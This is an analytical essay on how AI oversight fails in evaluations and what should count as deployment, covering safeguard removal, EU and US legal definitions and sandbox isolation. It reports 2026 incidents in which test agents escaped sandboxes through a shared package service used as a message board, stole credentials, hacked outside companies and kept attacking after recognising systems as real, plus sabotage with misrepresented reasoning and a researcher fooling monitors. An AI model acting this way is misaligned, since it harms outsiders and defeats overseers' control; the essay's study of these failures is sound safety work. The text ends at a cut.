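# Where laboratory study of AI governance failures ends and harmful deployment begins

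## What this research is and why it carries risk

Some AI safety research studies how the oversight of AI systems fails. A company that uses an AI model relies on people, procedures and technical checks to notice unwanted behaviour and stop it. Reading the procedures does not reveal whether they work. For example, a rule may require a manager to approve every large payment, but the manager may approve requests that arrive late in the day without checking them. To find out whether human reviewers, automated monitors and company rules would catch a misbehaving AI agent, researchers have to give an agent the chance to misbehave and watch the reviewers and monitors as closely as the agent.

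Researchers learn about governance failures by giving an AI agent a chance to misbehave, often after switching off some of its protections. This also creates the risk, because the agent may take that chance. If any part of the experiment has a live connection to the outside world, the harm can be real.

### A mock company

Suppose a research team sets up a fictional wholesaler that exists only on the team's own servers. It has a ledger, a mailbox, forty made-up suppliers and a payment tool that moves imaginary money. The team asks an AI model to pay the month's invoices under one rule, which is that the finance office, played by a team member, must approve any payment above £10,000. The team then puts the model under pressure by making an £18,000 invoice due at five o'clock, sending increasingly angry emails from the supplier, and having the reviewer not answer. The model can wait and miss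 the deadline, or it can split the invoice into two payments of £9,000, neither of which needs approval.

The model in this story is an agent, an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The glossary in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Agents are useful largely because nobody has to supervise them, so a company has to add any supervision itself, which usually slows the agent somewhat.

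The whole structured test is called an evaluation, and each attempt at it is a run. Teams repeat runs because the same model may wait in one and split the invoice in the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and instructions that a developer adds to a released model, such as a filter that blocks messages resembling fraud.

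The team's servers form a sandbox, a computing environment that isolates what runs inside it from other systems. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes sandboxes as a way to test agents safely while restricting their access to outside systems and data. The scope of the test is the set of targets, actions and parts of the network it permits. Here the agent may use the ledger, the mailbox and the payment tool, but may not leave the team's servers.

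The oversight architecture consists of the reviewer, the approval rule and any program that monitors the ledger. A governance failure occurs when this architecture does not detect the behaviour, does not act on it, or acts too late. For example, a monitor may flag the two £9,000 payments, but a tired reviewer may approve them anyway. Anthropic reported a small failure of this type in its own training process. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

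*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither checking an agent's finished work, such as the company's accounts, nor testing the agent thoroughly beforehand is sufficient. Checking outputs misses some of the errors that AI systems make. Testing in advance cannot cover every sequence of actions, because an agent is meant to find its own way through a task, and testing long sequences costs more than most companies can pay. Somebody, such as the company's reviewer, therefore has to supervise the agent while it works. If that is right, safety depends on the supervisor, who needs testing like any other safety component.

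### Four kinds of study

A capability test measures what a model can do. In the mock company, the team would explicitly tell the agent to get £18,000 past the reviewer and see whether it succeeds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or misread the task, so a tester has to rule out those explanations before concluding anything from the failure.

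Hacking ability is the clearest current example. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Such a result shows a developer how much hacking ability its safeguards will have to restrain.

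A propensity test, such as the invoice with the five o'clock deadline, measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the ability to perform an action from the inclination to perform it in actual deployment. Inclination is hard to measure on its own because a model too weak to forge an approval looks the same as one that never would. *PropensityBench* (2025) addresses this by giving the agent a dangerous ability as a ready-made tool, so that the test measures whether the agent chooses to use it. The agent then receives messages that increase the pressure while the task remains unfinished.

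UK AISI built a larger test of this kind for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In its 297 scenarios, the model acts as a research agent doing safety research at a fictional AI company. None of the four Claude models sabotaged the work unprompted. The evaluators also gave the models a task history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, its outputs misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time.

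The tests found no unprompted sabotage, but this offers only limited reassurance. If the scenarios were independent samples of a model's real work, a model that sabotaged 1% of its tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 297 without sabotage. UK AISI also found that every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when prompted to, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Propensity tests are still useful because they estimate how likely a model is to use a dangerous skill it has, which capability tests cannot do.

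An oversight test studies whoever watches the agent. The team might script the agent to split the invoice and record whether the finance office notices. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a similar test of an automated supervisor. One AI model watches another work in a simulated back office and, before each irreversible action, must either let the agent proceed or step in. It may step in only once per run, by substituting a single action of its own. Letting a mistake through counts against the supervisor, and so does interrupting an agent that was going to succeed, which discourages needless interference.

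Human supervisors are harder to study, and the few available results are unfavorable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small but important errors. A redesigned display let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so the added confidence may leave them worse placed than before.

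Oversight tests are the closest to governance failure itself, but they have the weakest evidence behind them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that research and practice have diverged as a result. Whole organisations get even less attention, and audits of how they handle safety remain uncommon. Singapore AISI observes that the danger from a worrying discovery depends largely on what the company does next, since one company may escalate it and another may play it down. A volunteer who checks an agent's answers for an hour also works under very different conditions from a finance clerk at the end of the quarter. The obvious remedy is to test real offices with real staff, but that makes an experiment much harder to confine.

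Some teams also deliberately train a model to misbehave. Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could cheat on, and in simulated tests the model then attacked imitation systems more severely than it had before that training. Researchers can use such work to trace bad behaviour to a cause and to test monitors on a model known to misbehave. Such a test is useful because a monitor that reports nothing about a well-behaved model might also miss bad behaviour.

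These studies are related because an agent does this kind of damage only when three conditions hold together. It must be able to cause the harm, it must be inclined or instructed to, and oversight must fail to stop it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that safety assessment has historically concentrated on capability. That was reasonable while models were weak, because a model that cannot break into a network is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations. But according to Singapore AISI, several developers say their evaluations no longer rule out high levels of risk from hacking or biological misuse. The case for safety therefore depends more on the claims that a model would not misbehave and that somebody would catch it if it did. Testing either claim realistically means giving a capable agent freedom to act.

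### Why the safeguards come off

Suppose the agent in the mock company has its fraud filter switched on and fails to get the money past the reviewer. The team has learned that the filter stopped one attempt, but not whether the model could commit the fraud, which the team will need to know when someone finds a way round the filter. For this reason, many teams run capability tests with safeguards off. Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives the goal as "to measure what the underlying model can do". Evaluations also tend to underestimate risk, because the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do. Singapore AISI lists testing without safeguards among the ways to reduce that bias.

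Teams differ in how many safeguards they remove. A team may remove only the usual monitoring and the classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. The model then keeps its safety training and may still decline a request. A "helpful-only" version also lacks the trained refusals. Anthropic sometimes tests with helpful-only versions, though for many cybersecurity evaluations it removes only the classifiers and monitoring.

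UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls disabled filters and open internet access common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models, and OpenAI likewise says their purpose is to measure underlying capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also encourages testing with reduced safeguards by committing its signatories to give qualified outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains.

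Testing a model without its safeguards produces scores for a version the public will not use, a caveat that UK AISI attaches to its own network test. More seriously, it removes a barrier that, in a released product, stands between the model and whatever it can reach. Without the safeguards, a team depends mainly on containment, the measures that keep a test's effects within their intended limits. These include monitoring, the ability to stop a run and, most importantly, isolation, which means that no path leads from the test environment to systems outside it. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A month later it conceded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

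A small mistake can defeat a single layer of protection. If someone on the team copied the mock company's payment tool from a working system and left the bank connection in place, the agent would split the invoice as before and the record of the run would look the same, but £18,000 would leave a real account. The colleague playing the finance office would think this was an exercise and have no reason to act quickly. The harm depends on the bank connection, which the agent and the reviewer may both be unable to see.

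In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed evaluations in which agents with reduced safeguards had acted on real systems outside the test. Some of those systems belonged to organisations that had no part in the research.

A team may not be able to confine this work at all, because the agents under test are good at getting through barriers. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, doubts that better sandboxes will solve the problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he points to the difficulty of building a box that is "secure against a thing that is much smarter than you". Even if a team succeeds, outsiders would struggle to confirm it, because the mock company with a live bank connection and the one without it produce identical records until money goes missing. Outside evaluators are also badly placed to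 make a careless team stop, because developers grant them access voluntarily and, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable and badly behaved model could do its damage during training or internal tests. Rules that apply only when a model reaches the public would come too late to prevent that damage, so it matters a great deal which uses of a model count as deployment.

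## What counts as deployment

Developers use the word "deployment" in more than one sense, and it only sometimes includes use by their own staff. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "deployed several snapshots" of Claude Opus 4.6 for internal use during training, but it also wrote that it had used versions of Opus 4.7 internally "before deploying it". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, quotes both sentences.

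If "deployment" means release, a developer can use a model internally for a long time before any rule tied to deployment applies. OpenAI's staff, for example, had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did.

### Four places to draw the line

The simplest definition of deployment is public release. Under it, a developer deploys a model when it first lets people outside the company use it for their own purposes, whether or not they pay and whether access is open to everyone or limited to three corporate customers.

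If deployment means productive use, it can start long before a model is released. On this view, a developer deploys a model when anyone, including its own staff, relies on it for work whose result they want for its own sake. If an engineer asks an unreleased model to repair a billing program and then installs the repair, the developer has deployed the model. If the engineer only wants to see how well the model does and discards the repair, it is a test.

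A third candidate criterion is live connection, which does not depend on purpose. Under this criterion, deployment begins when the model can exchange data with any system that somebody uses for something other than the test. Reading counts as well as writing, since fetching a web page sends a request to somebody's server.

The last candidate is effect on outsiders. Under this test, deployment begins when the model's actions could affect a person or organisation that has not agreed to take part, such as by changing their money, computers, rights or beliefs. This often coincides with a live connection, but not always. An agent connected to the team's own office printer can hardly affect an outsider, whereas thousands of strangers may run code written by an isolated model if a researcher copies it into a public software library.

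### The statutory definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer", roughly anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but it does not define deployment. Most of its duties depend on two other events, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines the first as "the first making available" of a system or general-purpose model "on the Union market". Making available means supplying it, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity". Putting a system into service means supplying it for its provider's intended purpose, either "for first use directly to the deployer" or "for own use in the Union". Because own use counts, a provider can put a system into service without having a customer.

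Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts any system or model that somebody built and put into service only for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The second exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. If a provider meets the Act's conditions for these tests, running them does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

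The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, kept this wording. But it widened the range of high-risk systems that companies may test in real conditions, and a new Article 60a lets member states permit such tests for further products, including machinery.

The exception for real-world testing fits accidents badly. Suppose a team builds a closed hacking test for an unreleased model, and the agent gets out and attacks a real company's server. The agent is now operating in real-world conditions, but the team was not testing the system for its intended purpose in the real world or checking compliance with the Act. Read literally, the exception may not apply, and paragraph 8 might still exclude the run from the Act during the attack. Other EU law would still apply, as paragraph 8 requires.

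Whether the Act covers a developer's internal use of its own models is an open question, which Pistillo examines in detail. The argument for coverage starts from "own use", because a developer that gives its staff in the EU an internal AI system seems to supply that system for its own use there. The Act separates systems from models, and a general-purpose model comes under the Act only once its developer places it on the market. But under Recital 97, an explanatory passage of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. A coding agent, which joins a model to tools and permissions, is such a system. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

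However, few people would ordinarily say that a company places a tool on the market by giving it to its own staff. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal deployment unless the developer built and deployed the system solely for scientific research, but that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act. An agent that writes both research code and product code would not seem to qualify for the research exception.

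*Recital 97*, a part of the Act's explanatory text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, comes close to drawing the line at effects on outsiders. It says the duties on general-purpose models do not apply to purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and "the rights of natural persons are not affected". However, the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, should always remain subject to their duties.

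California's law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives in full, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines deploying one as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore give an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model without deploying it, no matter what the evaluator then connects it to.

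SB 53 does cover some internal use, because a large developer's published safety framework must address the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". But this applies to catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An agent that breaks into one company's servers will usually cause far less harm than that. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, calls serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk an emerging problem for US lawmakers.

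New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law in many respects. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. On their own, those words would cover an unreleased model running in a New York laboratory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. It adds that companies that only use or host other firms' models are not frontier developers, so most outside evaluators would have no duties under the Act.

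### Five hard cases

The table applies the four candidate lines to five situations. "Yes" means that the situation counts as deployment.

| Case | Public release | Productive use | Live connection | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | No | No | No | No |
| Training run that may browse the live web | No | No | Yes | Yes, though slight if the model can only read |
| Unreleased model lent to an outside evaluator | No | No | Depends on the evaluator's set-up | Depends on the evaluator's set-up |
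| Coding agent used by the developer's own staff | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, since its code can end up in products |
| Test message sent to a real stranger | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If deployment means public release, none of the five counts, not even the message to a stranger. Defining it as productive use is little better. That definition includes a staff agent that corrects a typing error in an internal memo, but excludes an agent that tricks a stranger into revealing a password purely so that researchers can see whether it will.

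Whether browsing counts as deployment depends on the model's permissions. A model that only reads pages adds a little traffic to other people's servers. If it can also fill in forms, it can post comments, open accounts and place orders, and the people who handle these cannot tell that they come from a training exercise.

When a developer lends a model to an outside evaluator, the same question applies to the evaluator's systems. METR, one of the main outside evaluators, wrote in August 2026 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is somewhat reassuring, though METR was checking its own work. Lending also gives attackers another place to steal access to the model. In the same notice, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its paid access to public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they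 reached nothing sensitive. If they had stolen access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, the evaluation could have led to outsiders being harmed even though the agent never left the sandbox.

### Agents at work inside four developers

The coding agent is the most common of the five cases, and METR has studied it more closely than any other outside body. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it studied whether these agents could do serious harm, whether they would try, and whether the companies' monitoring would stop them. METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

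METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. Its main finding was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier versions to become much more plausible within months.

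METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases that METR collected to judge whether agents would misbehave. In each, an agent had clearly acted against its user's intentions, and in 25 the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody about it. METR took 24 of the 44 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models), and believes most of these happened during real use. Another 18 came from METR's own capability tests, and two came from companies that asked not to be named.

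METR chose its 18 test cases as the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and the public cases depend on what developers decided to publish, so the number 44 should not be read as a rate. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces from the logs, but this is limited reassurance, because an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

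The better evidence that unreleased models act on the world comes from ordinary engineering work. METR found agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies, where they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check. This work changes real code on real servers before any release. It mostly affects the developer's own systems, so it does not by itself show that outsiders are at risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the clearest case of harm to an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, got out of an internal evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

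Based on its study, METR thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising, for risks from misbehaving models, than assessing each model when it goes public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Public release has one advantage as a legal trigger, because anybody can see when it happens.

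### The case for effect on outsiders

The argument for drawing the line at outsiders runs as follows:

1. Rules start at deployment in order to protect people from what a model does.
2. Outsiders need this protection most, because they have not accepted the risk and do not know to watch for it.
3. Whether a model can harm an outsider depends on what it can reach and do. It does not depend on whether the developer has released the model or wants the output.
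4. A rule that starts at release or at productive use will therefore sometimes start too late.
5. A rule that starts at any live connection will usually start in time, but it includes harmless connections and omits harm that a person carries out of the laboratory by hand.
6. So the rules should start when a model's actions could affect an outsider.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the claim about reach, since an unreleased prototype with no productive task took part in it. The opening premise is easier to dispute, because some rules exist to inform customers and serve no purpose until a model has them. For example, SB 53's transparency report must state such things as a model's languages and intended uses, so it makes sense for it to be due at release. The argument therefore applies to rules meant to prevent harm, but not to rules about product information.

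The line concerns a run's possible effects on outsiders, and a team can list many of these in advance by going through the agent's accounts, tools and network access. A rule based on actual effects would be no use beforehand, because nobody knows for certain whether a run has affected an outsider until it is over. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack. The law already relies on similar forecasts, since SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

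Forecasts fail when a team is wrong about its own set-up. In the mock company with the forgotten bank connection, the researchers would have listed no outsiders, in good faith. A run must therefore count as deployment unless the team can show that the agent has no route to an outsider.

If deployment includes any experiment with "any possible effect" on the outside world, even a closed simulation counts, because nearly every computer has some path outward. Servers receive software updates, staff carry laptops in and out, and somebody eventually reads the results and acts on them. To be useful, the definition needs a threshold. It could count only the routes that an agent with the model's measured skills might plausibly use, together with whatever people are likely to do with its output. A locked-down server may offer no such route to a weak model but several to one that is better at hacking,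 so an experiment could become deployment when the team swaps in a newer model and changes nothing else. That is inconvenient for the team, but it seems right, because the danger has changed too.

Nobody has yet said what the threshold should be, but it would have to cover a whole series of runs rather than each run separately. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand runs is about 63%. Evaluators do repeat cybersecurity tests thousands of times.

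The most damaging objection to drawing the line at harm to outsiders is that it ignores harm to the developer's own oversight. If a coding agent used by staff quietly weakens the program that monitors other agents, no outsider is harmed, but the next failure is more likely to go unnoticed. METR has some evidence on how hard this would be. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitoring that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they do their hard thinking in readable text.

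The line can't be defended by saying that weaker oversight may eventually affect outsiders, because almost anything a developer does may eventually affect them, and the line would then have no threshold. It is better to concede the point and stop assuming that a single line is enough. SB 53 already does this. It defines "deploy" narrowly, but it also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A researcher can therefore provoke such deception in a closed simulation without causing a reportable incident, whereas the same deception by the staff's coding agent could be reportable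 even if it never affected an outsider.

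## Isolation and how it failed in 2026

If a run counts as deployment whenever its agent has a plausible route to an outsider, the team has to know which routes exist. Isolation is meant to close all of them, and teams build it in layers because each layer stops only one kind of movement. In OpenAI's main incident of 2026, the agents broke through a layer, while in Anthropic's and Meta's, a layer was missing.

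### The layers of isolation

The layer closest to the agent is usually a virtual machine, software that imitates a complete computer inside a real one. An agent that takes over a virtual machine controls only the imitation, which the team can delete before the next run. Many teams use containers as well, or instead. A container is lighter because it shares the core of its host's operating system, but a flaw in that core can let an agent through to the host. Virtual machines and containers both keep an agent away from the physical computer and its other programs, but they don't stop the agent from using any network connection the computer has.

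The network boundary, made up of firewalls and similar controls that limit which machines may exchange data, is meant to stop that. For the mock wholesaler, it would let the agent reach the tools in scope and refuse every other connection. Even an agent that had taken over its whole machine couldn't contact anyone outside. But a firewall mostly filters connections by destination, and it can't detect whether an agent is using a permitted connection for the permitted purpose.

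Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove a user's identity to a system. Restricting them limits what an agent can do once it reaches a system. The wholesaler's agent could do little harm with a live connection to a bank if nobody had given it a working login. Ideally, each run has its own credentials that work only inside the test and expire when it ends. If many runs share a credential, staff can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off the others, and the logs may not show which agent did what. A team also controls only its own credentials, and an agent that gets online can look for working ones that other people have left exposed, as often happens.

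The team also has to separate runs from one another. Most test environments include services that many runs share, such as a store of software packages or a cache of web pages. Agents doing programming work need packages constantly, and giving every run a private copy of everything would take storage and staff time. Where runs share a service, the team has to stop one agent from leaving anything there that another can read.

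The strictest layer is physical separation, or an air gap. No cable or radio link joins the test machines to any other network, and people carry data in and out by hand. An agent can't escape through a flawed or misconfigured firewall, because there is no connection to use. An air gap is difficult to arrange for an advanced model, which runs on racks of specialised chips, often far from the sandbox where its commands take effect. The team must either put those chips inside the gap too or connect them to the sandbox from outside, which breaks the air gap. None of the environments in the 2026 incidents was air-gapped, since agents reached the internet from all of them.

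### Why a shared service can undo the rest

The agent has to reach the package store, so the firewall lets its requests through. The store has to fetch new packages, so the firewall also lets it reach the internet. Every rule works as the team wrote it, but a path runs from the agent through the store to the outside world, and only the store's own software blocks it. If that software has a flaw, an agent may be able to make the store relay its messages. Yet teams install such stores partly as a precaution, because without one every sandbox would have to contact public package sites directly.

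The shared store also connects the runs. The earlier estimate, that one agent would escape on average over a thousand runs, assumed that the runs were independent. If the agents can leave notes in the store, the first one to find a way out can show the other 999 how. A team that had correctly estimated the risk of a single run could still be badly wrong about the damage from the whole series.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

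OpenAI's environment for cybersecurity tests had this design. The test in question, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through a service that the company hosted itself. In its August technical report, OpenAI added that each run had its own container, that some kinds of research work could also read web pages through a controlled cache, and that many runs used the same credential for the package service.

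The first signs came in May, from training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note in the service asking any agent that found the database to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using what they had read on the board.

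An internal team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice.

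The agents kept their control for another week. Late on 4 July they overloaded the service and it went down, which led to a second alert and a closer investigation. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

A few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are in UTC), agents were on the public internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board in the rebuilt service. On 9 July two agents took over the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's firewall blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the shared package service.

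Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The research model had been in training while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. The inaction in May therefore looks more harmful than the decision of 27 June, since stopping the June run would have ended only one evaluation, while closing the board in May might have kept the model from learning to look for a message board.

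Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and from 11 to 13 July they used these and weaknesses in the company's own systems to extend their access. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, which do live work for real users, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

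The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. They took a large private file from a user's account, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. The incident affected other outsiders less. The agents ran commands inside an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put online, and stored what they had taken in somebody's account on another service. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services besides Hugging Face.

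Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and contained it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system whose underlying model the company could not identify. Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models or published software, and it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The intrusion came from a safety test, but for several days Hugging Face believed it was dealing with a criminal. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data.

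OpenAI found out because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research systems. Over the following hours, agents took administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

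On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. It alerted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Its first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the attack on OpenAI, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

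Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the history as one of missed warnings, which is only partly right. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But in May and June people saw what the agents were doing and let the work continue. In July they repaired the damaged service and then restarted the evaluation whose agents had damaged it. More monitoring alone would not have fixed the oversight process, because it detected problems several times and led to too little action.

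### Anthropic's open connection

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching them for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported that six had led to unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each at a different organisation, the earliest in April.

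In these cases the test environments had never been isolated. Irregular, a security company that builds tests for several AI developers, had supplied them. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, and neither company knew. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not limit where the model could look for it.

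The false statement about the internet probably made matters worse. An agent told that it may be online has a reason to check whether a company it encounters is real. These agents could instead use the statement to explain away anything real they encountered, and they did so to different degrees.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it could not reach the fictional target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also deleted some records.

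Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code in a public software library. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials found there to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

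The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped the attack.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a brief public response, Irregular called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

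Anthropic's first count was too low because its search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for an outside review. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the rest of Anthropic's work, but the first search shows that a developer can easily miss an incident even when looking for that kind.

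### Meta and Moonshot

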